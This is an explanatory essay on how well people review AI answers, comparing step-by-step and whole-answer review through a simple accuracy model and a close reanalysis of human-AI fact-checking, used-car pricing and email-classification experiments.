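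Jain and colleagues' experiments come closer to step-by-step review. They built an AI fact-checker that splits a sentence into separate claims, searches for evidence on each, and rates each claim and the sentence as a whole. On 1,918 sentences from real chatbot responses, it was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for people working alone. The researchers then varied how much of its work people saw, concentrating on sentences where it was unsure. When people saw its explanations, ratings and confidence, they over-relied on it. Seeing only the search results and selected evidence helped them when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. With practice, people improved at the task, and the evidence no longer helped them.

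That result supports giving reviewers evidence they can check for themselves, and it is a reason to be cautious about showing the AI's verdict beside that evidence. It doesn't show whether decomposition helps, because the fact-checker split the sentences in every version.

### How accurate a step-by-step reviewer has to be

A simple model makes the argument for step review more precise. Suppose that an answer depends on k steps and that the AI gets each one right with probability a. On single steps, the reviewer has a catch rate of d and a false-alarm rate of f. After review, the chance that a step is right is:

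Step accuracy = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)d

The chance that the whole answer is right is this figure to the power k.

The model assumes that the list of steps is correct, that errors on different steps are independent, and that the answer is right only if every step is. It also assumes that the reviewer is equally good at every step and doesn't tire. Among claims that join their parts with "and", like the GATS one, the model covers only true claims.

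Requiring every step to be right is demanding. EleutherAI, a research group, had GPT-3 solve nested arithmetic problems either directly or in steps. Working in steps was much better at every depth, but accuracy still fell from 66% with one level of nesting to 39% with two and 17% with three. (The direct answers went from 15% to 4% to 2%.)

The table below uses the earlier example of an AI that gets 90% of steps right, with three steps per answer. The catch and false-alarm rates are hypothetical. The middle columns show how reviewing each step affects whole answers.

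| Type of review | Wrong answers corrected | Correct answers overturned | Final answers right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No review | 0% | 0% | 72.9% |
| Each step, d = 0.6 and f = 0.02 | 55% | 6% | 83.6% |
| Each step, d = 0.6 and f = 0.10 | 47% | 27% | 65.9% |
| Whole answer, catch rate 0.4 and false-alarm rate 0.05 | 40% | 5% | 80.1% |

As supporters hope, the careful step reviewer corrects more wrong answers than the whole-answer reviewer and overturns about as many correct ones. The step reviewer with the higher false-alarm rate also corrects more wrong answers than the whole-answer reviewer, but the team is less accurate than the AI alone. This reviewer's false-alarm rate is 10% per step, and a correct answer survives only if the reviewer leaves all three of its steps alone, which happens 73% of the time.

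Step review improves on the AI only if it corrects more steps than it spoils, which means that (1 − a)d must be greater than a × f. Rearranged, the condition is:

d/f > a/(1 − a)

At a = 0.9, the catch rate has to be more than nine times the false-alarm rate. The careful reviewer's ratio is 30, and the other step reviewer's is 6. A step reviewer who catches 60% of wrong steps would need a false-alarm rate below about 3.5% to also beat the whole-answer reviewer.

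Splitting makes this condition harder to meet. The unsplit answer in the example is right 72.9% of the time, so a whole-answer reviewer needs a ratio of only 2.7 to improve on the AI. With three steps the ratio is 9, and with ten equally difficult steps it would be 31. Each step is more likely to be right than the whole answer, so the reviewer must leave more correct work alone for every error. If the whole-answer reviewer in the table had the same rates on single steps, 0.4 and 0.05, the final answers would be right 71.7% of the time, slightly less often than with no review. The case for step review therefore depends on people being considerably better at judging a step than a whole answer.

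A more accurate AI is also harder for reviewers to improve on. At a = 0.99, the catch rate must be more than 99 times the false-alarm rate for review to help. Among 10,000 steps, 100 would be wrong, and a reviewer who caught 60 of them would have to overturn fewer than 60 of the 9,900 correct steps. The careful reviewer in the table would lower the accuracy of three-step answers from 97.0% to 93.0%. A workflow that improves results with one model could therefore worsen them with a more accurate successor, even if the reviewers are just as skilled.

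Measured ratios vary widely. Voters in Soylent discarded bad edits at about three times the rate of good ones. In the face-matching experiment by Kokje and colleagues, people who saw the AI's advice from the start corrected its errors at about 12 times the rate they overturned its correct answers. At that ratio, people reviewing an AI that is right 92.5% of the time would introduce about as many errors as they fix, though the rates were rough and the task was a single question.

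The settings that rejected the most false claims in Ought's experiment rejected them only 1.6 times as often as true claims. The verdicts still beat chance because about half of the claims were false. If 90% of the claims had been true, the same rejection rates would have produced the right verdict only 47% of the time. These settings rejected 58% of true claims, but the judges may not have been especially suspicious. The arguments averaged about four steps, so if errors were independent, wrongly rejecting about 19% of sound steps would be enough to reject that many true claims.

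The model holds d and f fixed, but they probably depend on what the reviewer sees. If plausible steps make wrong answers more convincing, the catch rate will fall. With d = 0.2 and f = 0.02, step review would raise accuracy only from 72.9% to 73.4%, compared with 80.1% from reviewing the whole answer.

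## The case that steps persuade, burden and distract the reviewer

In some experiments, plausible reasoning made people more willing to accept wrong answers. Critics of step-by-step review also argue that checking every step may take more effort than people are willing to give, and that someone who judges the parts separately may miss a problem that is visible only when they are considered together. Much of the evidence is indirect because it comes from research on AI explanations and crowdsourcing.

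### Reasoning that looks like proof

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, recruited 1,626 crowdworkers to work with an AI on one of three tasks: deciding whether beer reviews were positive, deciding whether book reviews were positive, or answering logic questions from the US law school admission test (LSAT). They chose questions on which people and the AI did about equally well. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. Earlier experiments in which explanations seemed to improve decisions had used AIs that were much more accurate than the people, so anything that made people follow the AI more often would have helped.

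One group saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Other groups also saw an explanation, which was highlighted text in the reviews and a short written argument for the LSAT questions. On beer reviews, people were right 89% of the time without an explanation and 88% of the time with one. Explanations didn't significantly change overall accuracy on any task. They tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right, but on beer reviews and LSAT questions they made people less accurate when the AI was wrong.

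For the LSAT questions, one of the researchers wrote a supporting argument for each wrong option, matching the tone and length of the arguments for the right ones. A participant who judged an argument by how it sounded would have had no reason to reject the wrong answer.

One exception was book reviews, where explaining the AI's answer improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see the AI's mistakes on this task and learned to rely on it less. Participants found out after each review whether they had been right, which would have helped them learn this.

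Psychologists knew about related problems long before these experiments. In the illusion of explanatory depth, people believe they understand how something works better than they do, until they have to explain it. Other research has found that explanations with very little content can convince people.

Highlighted words are very different from the fluent paragraphs that language models write. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) caution in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* that much of the evidence on reliance comes from conventional tools and may not apply to generative AI. However, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested persuasion directly in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They asked 308 people eight hard factual questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Participants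 saw answers from a fictional model called Theta, which was right half of the time. The answers came alone, with an explanation, with links to three sources, or with both.

The published accuracy figures imply these catch rates and false-alarm rates:

| Shown with the answer | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers overturned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 21.8% | 32.8% |
| Explanation | 17.2% | 21.8% |
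| Sources | 31.8% | 26.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 23.1% | 20.1% |

The catch rates are low partly because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. People overturned wrong answers more often than correct ones only when sources were present. Adding an explanation lowered both rates, with or without sources.

Whether persuasion is harmful overall depends on the AI's accuracy. If the rates in the table stayed the same, adding an explanation to the sources would reduce correct decisions only if the AI was right less than about 57% of the time. Above that accuracy, the explanation would lead to more correct decisions overall, but reviewers would also accept more of the AI's errors.

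Supporters of step-by-step review can reply that reasoning sometimes exposes an error. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. People caught 30.3% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 16.7% of those with consistent ones. This result comes from only three questions. It also can't show whether a slip in the reasoning would lead people to reject correct answers, because none of the explanations for correct answers contained a contradiction.

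They can also point out that these participants saw the AI's answer before they decided anything. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to think independently, and suggest showing the AI's prediction only after the person gives a first answer. People who answer the steps themselves before seeing the AI's verdicts should be harder to persuade. Withholding the AI's explanations and ratings also avoided over-reliance in Jain and colleagues' experiments.

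Steps may still be persuasive in ways that a single paragraph isn't. Four of the 16 people in a preliminary study by Kim and colleagues took ChatGPT's step-by-step format as a sign that it was showing how it had reached its answers. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) found that people followed an AI's advice more when they could see that its parts agreed, although agreement didn't make the advice any more likely to be right. A list of three sub-facts all marked True might have the same effect.

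### Whether checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that over-reliance is partly a choice. People weigh the effort of checking the AI against what they expect to gain. In simplified form, checking is worthwhile if:

Chance that the AI is wrong × chance of catching the error × value of correcting it > cost of checking

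If the AI is wrong a fifth of the time and a correct answer earns the reviewer 50 cents, checking the AI's answer is worth at most 10 cents. If a correct answer earns one cent, checking is worth at most a fifth of a cent, and a reviewer might reasonably skip it.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea with mazes that had four possible exits. An AI suggested an exit and was usually right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall.

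On small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference to over-reliance. On the largest, a 50-by-50 grid, it reduced over-reliance and, in an exploratory analysis, also raised accuracy. Following a highlighted path across a large maze takes much less work than solving the maze, but a small maze is easy to solve anyway. Vasconcelos and colleagues think explanations failed in earlier experiments because checking them took about as much effort as doing the task. Checking may also have taken that much effort on the LSAT questions, where participants hardly ever reported using the explanations to check the AI.

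Another of their experiments replaced the highlighted path with written directions, such as "left, up, right". The directions described the AI's route completely and accurately, but people over-relied on the AI more than they did with the highlighted path. An exploratory analysis found no difference between written directions and no explanation. A complete list of steps may therefore be of little use if following it is hard work.

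The same research is also the best reply to the workload objection, because people over-relied on the AI less when checking became easier or more rewarding. Over-reliance fell to zero when the AI's path changed colour after crossing a wall, though only 15 people saw that version. Raising the bonus for each correct maze from one cent to 50 cents also reduced over-reliance. If splitting a question makes the AI's errors much easier to find, people should find more of them.

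But mazes are an unusually favourable case, because every wrong answer came with a visible mistake that anyone could recognise. A false statement about which countries have joined a treaty looks just like a true one, so the reviewer has to read the evidence. The experiments also concentrated on over-reliance, so they provide little evidence on whether easier checking changes the false-alarm rate.

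Many people won't look at evidence even when it is one click away. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source. People spent 2.1 minutes on a question when they opened a source and 1.1 minutes when they didn't. When Theta was wrong, those who opened a source caught the error 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open them. Some of that difference may be because more careful people are more likely to open sources.

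Splitting an answer also means that each check is less likely to find anything. Using the earlier notation, in which the AI gets a step right with probability a and the reviewer catches a wrong step with probability d, the time needed to correct one wrong step is:

Time per corrected step = time per step ÷ ((1 − a) × d)

Suppose each step takes a minute to check, the AI gets 90% of steps right, and the reviewer catches 60% of the wrong ones. The reviewer will spend about 17 minutes checking for each error caught. If the AI gets 99% of steps right, that rises to nearly three hours. Reviewers who find almost no errors in that time have good reason to start skimming.

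Designers can prevent skipping by requiring an answer to every step, as He and colleagues did in their multi-step workflow. This resembles the cognitive forcing functions discussed earlier and may have the same drawback. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that forcing functions reduced people's reliance on correct predictions as well as wrong ones. People may also enter an answer without reading the evidence first.

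### What only the whole shows

Suppose a student's grades have slipped a little, a tuition payment is late, and a parent has just lost a job. An employee who judges academic record, finances and family background separately might find each one unremarkable, while someone who reads the whole file might see that the student is about to drop out. The AI could assess every part reasonably and still misjudge the student's risk of dropping out.

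Crowdsourcing researchers met a similar problem when they moved from small edits to larger projects. In *Flash Organizations*, Valentine, Retelny and colleagues argue that workflows made of very small tasks suit only goals so simple and modular that someone can plan the entire path in advance. Their system organises online workers into teams with roles and hierarchies, so they can adapt as a project develops.

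*No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough* (Retelny, Valentine and Bernstein, 2018) argues more broadly that crowdsourcing workflows constrain complex work. According to 1Cademy's study notes on this research, *Workflows Prevent Workers from Pivoting*, the workflow's strict constraints kept workers from changing course even after they had identified a better option. The notes add that workers tended to think about their own part and not the final product, because each person could complete a step alone.

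The comparison is only an analogy, because these workers were producing something together, whereas a reviewer judges what an AI has already produced. It also fits some questions poorly, such as the trade-agreement claim, which divides into independent parts about as cleanly as a question can. The objection is stronger for the student's file, or for any question where the reviewer might discover halfway through that the steps are wrong.

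Ought's experiment provides more direct evidence. Its judges missed the false claim about high-school activists when the evidence against it was spread throughout a film review.

The previous section's hypothetical example assumed that every wrong answer contains at least one wrong step. Under that assumption, the careful step reviewer corrected 55% of wrong answers and the whole-answer reviewer corrected 40%. If 27% of wrong answers had no wrong steps, the step reviewer would also correct only about 40%.

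The obvious remedy is to end with a review of the whole answer, as Kahneman's army interviewers ended with an overall rating, but that review can also introduce errors. After the careful step reviewer has finished, 83.6% of the answers are right. A final reviewer who overturns 5% of those must also correct more than about a quarter of the wrong answers to improve accuracy. That may be difficult for someone who has just approved every step, particularly if the steps are persuasive.

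A workflow can also let people change the steps. 1Cademy's *Supporting Open-Ended Adaptation in Future Crowdsourcing Platforms* recommends treating the workflow as a scaffold that workers can edit. In an AI system, a reviewer who noticed that the list ignored a parent's job loss could add a step about it. This is more work for reviewers, who have to think about what the list should contain as well as whether each item is right.

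### What the two sides predict

An experiment can test the disagreement between supporters and critics of step-by-step review. If steps make errors easier to find, the catch rate should rise with little increase in the false-alarm rate. If steps mainly persuade reviewers, both rates should fall, as they did when Kim and colleagues added explanations.

If checking is too much work, people who are free to skip steps will probably spend little time on them and catch few extra errors. Requiring an answer to every step will probably make people spend more time, but it could raise the false-alarm rate along with the catch rate. If lost context is the main problem, people will probably catch errors confined to one step and miss those that depend on several.

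An experiment comparing the two workflows therefore needs to report each one's catch rate, false-alarm rate and review time. A ten-point rise in the catch rate might justify doubling the time spent checking a hospital diagnosis, but probably not a beer review.

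## A direct comparison in three-step fact-checking

The fact-checking experiment by He and colleagues is the most direct test of the dispute so far. They gave 233 people the same ten claims, documents and AI verdicts, but varied whether people saw the AI's steps and whether they had to answer the steps themselves. People using the multi-step transparent workflow caught about as many of the AI's errors as people using the one-step workflow, but overturned more of its correct verdicts.

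He and colleagues found no overall benefit, but they conclude that the multi-step workflow can do better than the one-step workflow when the AI's advice is misleading, and that it can be effective for people who consider the steps carefully. Their published figures for each group's accuracy on each claim support both conclusions less than the wording suggests.

### Four versions of the task

Each participant used one of four versions:

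- **One-step:** People judged the whole claim, saw only the AI's verdict and made a final decision.
- **Steps shown:** The procedure was the same, but the AI's verdict came with its three sub-facts and its answer to each.
- **Multi-step:** People judged the three sub-facts one at a time before seeing the AI's verdict and its answers to the steps.
- **Document rating:** People followed the multi-step version and also rated each document as useless, partial support, full support or contradiction.

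Each version adds one feature to the version above it in the list. Comparing the first two therefore shows the effect of displaying the AI's steps, and comparing the middle two shows the effect of making people answer those steps. Comparing one-step with multi-step combines both effects, but is the relevant comparison for someone choosing between those workflows.

Every version used an answer-first setup, but people in the multi-step versions don't seem to have given a separate first verdict on the whole claim, since He and colleagues took their initial confidence from the three steps. RAIR and RSR are therefore less dependable for comparing the one-step and multi-step versions than measures that use only the final decision.

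He and colleagues registered three hypotheses before collecting data. They expected that showing the AI's steps would make people rely on it more, that the multi-step workflow would make reliance more appropriate, and that people who answered the steps more accurately would rely on the final advice more appropriately. Because there were three hypotheses, they required a p-value below 0.017 instead of the usual 0.05.

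They recruited 284 crowdworkers on Prolific and excluded 51 for failing attention checks, having missing data, finishing in under 15 minutes, or abandoning an answer that the AI had agreed with on three or more claims. The 15-minute minimum was the same for every version, although the multi-step versions required more work. It may have removed more hasty people from the one-step versions, which would make those versions look better. The one-step group ended up the smallest, with 54 people.

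The claims came from a pool of 1,127 that ProgramFC had split into exactly three sub-facts each. ProgramFC was right on 67.7% of that pool. He and colleagues sampled 40 claims, kept 15 with correct steps and chose ten of those. Five of the ten were true and five were false, and the AI was right on seven.

### Overall results

| Measure | One-step | Steps shown | Multi-step | Document rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
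| Team accuracy | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Agreement fraction | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Switch fraction | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Accuracy after first disagreeing with the AI | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| RAIR | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| RSR | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.46 |

The one-step group had the highest team accuracy, RAIR and RSR. He and colleagues therefore report no support for their hypothesis that the multi-step workflow would make reliance more appropriate. The one-step group was also the only one to match the AI's accuracy of 70%.

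The groups differed significantly in team accuracy (p = 0.002), but not in RAIR (p = 0.302) or in how often they switched to the AI's answer (p = 0.381). In the pairwise tests for accuracy, the one-step group ranked first and the document-rating group last. The one-step group was 4.6 percentage points more accurate than the multi-step group. A rough 95% interval for that difference, calculated from the published means and standard deviations, runs from just above zero to about nine points. The multi-step workflow was probably worse on these ten claims, but it's hard to say by how much.

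The striking RSR figures need cautious interpretation because the AI was wrong on only three claims. Each person's score therefore rests on at most three cases, and the standard deviations are correspondingly large, between 0.43 and 0.48.

### Errors caught and correct verdicts overturned

Because the groups' accuracy on each claim is public, it is possible to work out catch rates and false-alarm rates, which need only the final decision. (The text gives 62 people in the steps-shown group and 60 in the multi-step group. The percentages for individual claims fit only if those numbers are the other way round, but this doesn't affect the averages.)

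| Version | AI errors caught | Correct AI verdicts overturned | Team accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-step | 34.0% | 13.5% | 70.7% |
| Steps shown | 24.4% | 14.3% | 67.3% |
| Multi-step | 34.4% | 20.3% | 66.1% |
| Document rating | 32.2% | 25.6% | 61.8% |

Ten participants together would have seen 30 wrong AI verdicts and 70 correct ones. In the one-step group, ten people caught about 10 of the wrong verdicts and overturned about 9 of the correct ones. In the multi-step group, ten people also caught about 10 of the wrong verdicts, but they overturned about 14 of the correct ones.

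When the AI was wrong, the multi-step workflow had no advantage on average over the one-step workflow. It did have an advantage over the steps-shown version, where people caught ten points fewer of the AI's errors. Much of what He and colleagues say about misleading advice makes sense if it refers to that second comparison. If a designer has already decided to display the AI's steps, making people answer them first seems to undo the drop in errors caught that the display causes.

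Even this benefit has a drawback, because the multi-step group overturned more of the AI's correct verdicts than the steps-shown group did, by six percentage points. Assuming these rates stayed the same, the multi-step version would be more accurate than the steps-shown version only if the AI were right less than about 62% of the time, and more accurate than the one-step version only if the AI were almost always wrong.

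With three misleading claims and around 60 people in each group, the true difference in catch rate between one-step and multi-step could plausibly be ten points in either direction, so the experiment doesn't rule out a useful improvement in catching errors. The rise in false alarms is somewhat better established, though most of it comes from a single claim.

### What happened on individual claims

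The table gives the percentage of people who made the right final decision on the three claims where the AI was wrong, and on one claim where it was right.

| Claim | Truth | AI's verdict | One-step | Steps shown | Multi-step | Document rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Belmond hotels | True | False | 33.3 | 15.0 | 14.5 | 28.1 |
| A moth species | False | True | 9.3 | 8.3 | 25.8 | 24.6 |
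| Travelling Church | False | True | 59.3 | 50.0 | 62.9 | 43.9 |
| Adrian Haynes | True | True | 79.6 | 63.3 | 50.0 | 54.4 |

The multi-step group did better than the one-step group on two of the three misleading claims. One was about where a moth called *Teldenia strigosa* lives, who first described it and how long its forewings are. About a quarter of the multi-step group noticed that the AI had wrongly accepted this claim, compared with hardly anyone in the one-step group. This is the experiment's best evidence that working through steps can expose an error. On the other claim, about a group of American emigrants called the Travelling Church, the multi-step group led by less than four points, which could easily be chance.

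The multi-step group did much worse than the one-step group on the Belmond claim, where people had to overrule the AI on two sub-facts to reach the right answer. A third of the one-step group answered correctly, compared with about one in seven people in the multi-step and steps-shown groups.

These results may depend less on the AI's errors than on whether the claim was true. On the five true claims, accuracy was 75.2% in the one-step group and 62.9% in the multi-step group. On the five false claims, it was 66.3% and 69.4%, respectively. The multi-step group called 47% of the claims true, compared with 54% in the one-step group. People in the multi-step group may have become more willing to reject claims, which would raise accuracy on the moth claim and lower it on the Belmond claim even if they were no better at spotting the AI's mistakes.

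Splitting might do this because the multi-step workflow gives people three chances to doubt a claim. A claim is true only if all three parts are, so doubt about any one of them is a reason to reject it. But the document-rating group answered the same steps and called 55% of the claims true, so this can't be the whole explanation. The experiment had only five claims of each kind, so the explanation is best treated as a possibility that a larger experiment should check.

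The claim about Adrian Haynes shows most clearly how under-reliance can arise. Its sub-facts were that Haynes was a chief of the Native American Wampanoag people, that he served in the US Navy from 1943 to 1947, and that he was with a naval supply force in the 1944 invasion of Anzio in Italy. The AI correctly said that all three were true, but the documents did not contain enough evidence to settle one of them.

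Four in five people in the one-step group accepted the claim, compared with exactly half of the multi-step group. The difference is unlikely to be chance (p is about 0.001 in a simple comparison). Someone who reads the whole claim with a page of documents can find support for most of it and overlook the part that lacks evidence, whereas answering each part separately makes them consider the missing evidence. People in the multi-step group could choose "Uncertain" for that step, but they had to decide between True and False at the end.

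It's debatable whether designers should treat the rejection of this claim as a mistake. The AI had marked the sub-fact True based on documents that didn't establish it, and a fact-checker who won't approve a statement without evidence is doing the job properly. The measures still count the rejection as under-reliance because the claim happened to be true.

Without the Haynes claim, the gap in team accuracy between the one-step and multi-step groups shrinks from 4.6 points to 1.8, and the gap in false-alarm rates shrinks from about seven points to three. The multi-step group still does worse, but the evidence that splitting causes widespread under-reliance is much weaker.

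A second claim, about the BBC journalist Stephanie Flanders, also had a step that the documents couldn't settle, but the multi-step group was only three points behind on it. The claim was false, so people who rejected it because evidence was missing got the right answer.

### Whether showing the steps increased reliance

He and colleagues report support for their hypothesis that displaying the AI's steps makes people rely on it more. They write that the agreement fraction was significantly higher in the steps-shown group (0.83) than in the one-step group (0.80). In their pairwise tests, both groups scored higher than the two multi-step groups, but no difference is listed between the steps-shown and one-step groups. A rough test on the published means gives a p-value of about 0.3 for that difference. He's doctoral dissertation, *Towards Effective Human-AI Collaboration* (October 2025), repeats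 the statement alongside unchanged results.

RSR is better evidence that the display affected people. The two groups followed the same procedure until they received the advice, so any later difference between them comes from the display or from chance. RSR was 0.73 for people who saw only the AI's verdict and 0.47 for those who also saw its steps, and this difference was significant in the pairwise tests.

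The false-alarm rate did not fall with the steps, as it should have if they simply made the AI more persuasive. The Haynes claim again explains why. On the other six claims where the AI was right, people overturned 12.4% of its verdicts without the steps and 10.5% with them. On the Haynes claim, the share who rejected the AI's correct verdict rose from 20% to 37% with the steps. Listing the sub-facts may have drawn attention to the one that lacked evidence. The steps may therefore have made the AI more convincing in general but less convincing where a gap in the evidence was easy to see.

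### Careful work on the steps

The other favourable conclusion is that the multi-step workflow works for people who consider the steps carefully. He and colleagues first tried to encourage this care by asking people to rate the documents. But the document-rating group answered the steps less accurately than the multi-step group, caught slightly fewer of the AI's errors and overturned more of its correct verdicts. The gap was largest on the three false claims that the AI had correctly rejected, where the document-rating group's accuracy was about 73%, compared with 86% for the multi-step group. People may have been tired, or may have treated "partial support" as enough support.

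He and colleagues then pooled the multi-step and document-rating groups and split the participants at the median step accuracy. The half that was more accurate on the steps reached a team accuracy of 0.70, and the other half reached 0.58. They take this as support for the hypothesis that better work on the steps leads to more appropriate reliance.

The figures show a correlation, which we would expect for several ordinary reasons. People who read documents well will do better on both the steps and the whole claim, with or without a special workflow. The two scores also overlap, since getting all three sub-facts right nearly amounts to getting the claim right. And the less accurate half probably included more people from the document-rating group, who did worse anyway.

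Even taken at face value, the comparison doesn't favour the workflow. The better half of the people who answered steps scored 0.70, while the whole one-step group, including its careless members, scored 0.71. A fairer test would compare the more careful half of each group, and the one-step half would presumably score above 0.71.

Step accuracy was also not linked to resisting wrong advice (RSR), which was 0.56 in the more accurate half of participants and 0.55 in the less accurate half. The halves differed in accepting correct advice (RAIR), which was 0.59 and 0.41 respectively. Across individuals, step accuracy correlated with team accuracy (0.48) and RAIR (0.27), but not significantly with RSR (0.09). Accepting correct advice more often is useful, but supporters of step-by-step review mainly hope it will help people resist wrong advice.

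Step accuracy may also explain why the workflow didn't help more. On average, people answered 73% of the steps correctly, while the AI got 26 of the 30 right (87%). The two steps without enough evidence could account for at most seven points of that difference. People were therefore less accurate on the small questions than the AI they were supposed to check. This weakens the case for splitting, which assumed that people can judge a small question well even when they struggle with the large one. If their errors were independent, people who combined their own step answers by logic would have accepted a true claim only about 39% of the time (0.73³).

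### Workload, confidence and trust

Participants rated their workload on the NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire covering mental, physical and time demands, effort, frustration and how well people think they performed. The document-rating group reported significantly more mental demand than every other group and more frustration than the one-step group. The multi-step version without ratings was not significantly more demanding than the one-step version. This is mildly encouraging for splitting, since it suggests that three short questions with three documents each are manageable. Filling in a form about every document apparently made the task too demanding.

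Participants had little financial reason to check closely. They received £4 plus 5 pence for each correct decision. When the AI is wrong 30% of the time, even perfect checking earns an average of only 1.5 pence more per claim than accepting its answer, equal to about seven seconds' pay at the study's rate of £8 an hour. People in every group spent far longer than that, so they weren't just maximising their earnings. Still, a loan officer or doctor has much stronger reasons to be careful.

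In the two multi-step groups, confidence fell after people saw the AI's advice, and it changed more than in the one-step groups. He and colleagues read this as a sign of a more critical mindset. They also suggest a less favorable explanation, that people who get a step wrong trust the AI less when it disagrees with them, because they have no feedback on who is right.

That mechanism seems likely, because splitting creates many chances to disagree. If people get 73% of the steps right, the AI gets 87% right and their errors are independent, they will differ on at least one step in about 70% of claims. The real figure is probably lower, since people and the AI may find the same steps hard. Still, people who keep noticing that they disagree with the AI, often because they are wrong themselves, could easily conclude that it is less reliable than it is.

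Reported trust in the AI did not differ significantly between the four groups at the 0.017 threshold. Differences between individuals mattered more. People with a greater general tendency to trust automation agreed with the AI more often and had lower RSR. Those who said they knew more about language models trusted the AI more and had slightly lower team accuracy (a correlation of −0.16).

### Limits and later work

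The main weakness is that the comparison covers only ten claims. The results on the three misleading claims differ in direction, and removing the Haynes claim changes the overall gap by more than half. More participants would give a more precise estimate for these ten claims, but would not show whether the pattern holds for other claims.

The task also suited the multi-step workflow better than many real tasks would, because the AI had divided every claim correctly and the sub-facts were largely independent. He and colleagues acknowledge that workflows with dependent steps need separate research.

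The setting may have been unfavourable in other ways. The participants were crowdworkers who received no feedback on their answers, and 71% reported little or no knowledge of fact-checking. Professional fact-checkers might answer the steps more accurately than the AI did, which would remove one of the most likely reasons for the poor result. People who used the workflow for weeks might also learn when to doubt the AI's step answers.

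The AI's language models, GPT-3.5 and flan-t5-xl, date from January 2024 or earlier. Current models would make fewer errors on claims like these, but that would not obviously help the multi-step workflow. Suppose the AI were right 90% of the time, and people still caught its errors and rejected its correct verdicts at the same rates. The one-step group would then score about 81% and the multi-step group about 75%, both below the 90% they would get by accepting every verdict. Those rates would probably change, however, because a better system's remaining errors may be harder to see and its evidence may be easier to follow.

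He and colleagues conclude that no single workflow suits every case, and they suggest using a multi-step one when the AI has low confidence. That requires some sign of which verdicts are doubtful, which their participants didn't have. The experiment also can't show whether mixing workflows this way would work.

There doesn't appear to be a replication yet. He's dissertation reprints the study with the same numbers and lists the paper as under review for CSCW 2026, a conference on computer-supported cooperative work. Later research such as *From Review to Reuse* (2026), in which 20 people reviewed an AI agent's completed tasks, covers related questions in a different setting. He, Hemmer and colleagues (2025) released the original study's participant decisions, code and interfaces in *User Interaction Dataset for paper "Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance"*. The data include answers to individual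 steps, so a reanalysis could test whether people rejected the Haynes claim because of the sub-fact that lacked evidence.

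## Do visible steps expose errors or make advice more persuasive?

In a study by He and colleagues, people who saw an AI's three sub-facts beside its verdict caught fewer of its errors than people who saw only the verdict. Results from other tasks conflict. Seeing the parts of an AI's answer made people more willing to accept advice about used-car prices, whether it was right or wrong, but helped them notice wrong advice about suspicious emails. Much of the difference probably depends on whether people can check a part for themselves, whether they have to do anything with it, and how often the AI is wrong.

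### Used cars: when the parts agree

Mishra and colleagues asked 240 people in Germany and Austria to decide whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. Each person judged 16 cars from their photographs and specifications. Everyone saw GPT-5.1's overall verdict on each car, and half also saw its separate verdicts based on the photographs alone and on the specifications alone.

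The researchers chose the cars so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time both when the two partial verdicts agreed and when they disagreed. Agreement therefore gave participants no information about whether the advice was right. The table shows how they responded.

| Cars | Errors caught, parts hidden | Errors caught, parts shown | Correct advice overturned, parts hidden | Correct advice overturned, parts shown |
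| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parts agreed | 37.5% | 25.0% | 29.2% | 20.0% |
| Parts disagreed | 46.2% | 46.7% | 31.2% | 30.6% |
| All | 41.9% | 35.8% | 30.2% | 25.3% |

Across all the cars, showing the parts raised the odds that people followed correct advice (odds ratio 1.28, 95% confidence interval 1.08 to 1.52) and lowered the odds that they overrode wrong advice (odds ratio 0.75, 0.57 to 0.99). The change came almost entirely from the cars on which the parts agreed. When the parts disagreed, people behaved much the same whether or not they could see the conflict.

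Accuracy was 2.2 percentage points higher when the parts were visible, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .074). At the rates in the table, showing the parts would raise accuracy whenever the AI was right more than about 55% of the time, even though people would catch fewer of its errors. The most accurate group, which saw both the parts and short written explanations, scored 66.9% but would have scored 75% by accepting every AI verdict.

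Mishra and colleagues suggest that people may have treated the two partial verdicts as independent confirmation. Both came from the same model, so they could easily share a mistake. The experiment can't confirm this explanation. It also can't show why people didn't use disagreement as a warning, because the researchers didn't record whether participants looked at the partial verdicts for each car. Participants received no feedback on their decisions, and the screen didn't explain what a disagreement meant.

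In many real systems, agreement between the parts probably does make an answer more likely to be right. If the AI had been right on 85% of the cars where the parts agreed, the same change in behaviour would have raised accuracy on those cars by about six points, compared with about four in the experiment. People would still have caught a smaller share of the remaining errors.

The model also judged the photographs, the specifications and the two together in three separate requests, so the overall verdict wasn't based on the partial ones. Someone who found a flaw in the verdict on the photographs had therefore not necessarily found one in the overall verdict.

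### Emails: when the parts are observations

A concept bottleneck model first predicts whether certain features that people can understand, called concepts, are present, then calculates its answer from those concepts alone. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) tested one that classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent. Its six concepts included whether an email put the reader under time pressure and whether it asked for a reply.

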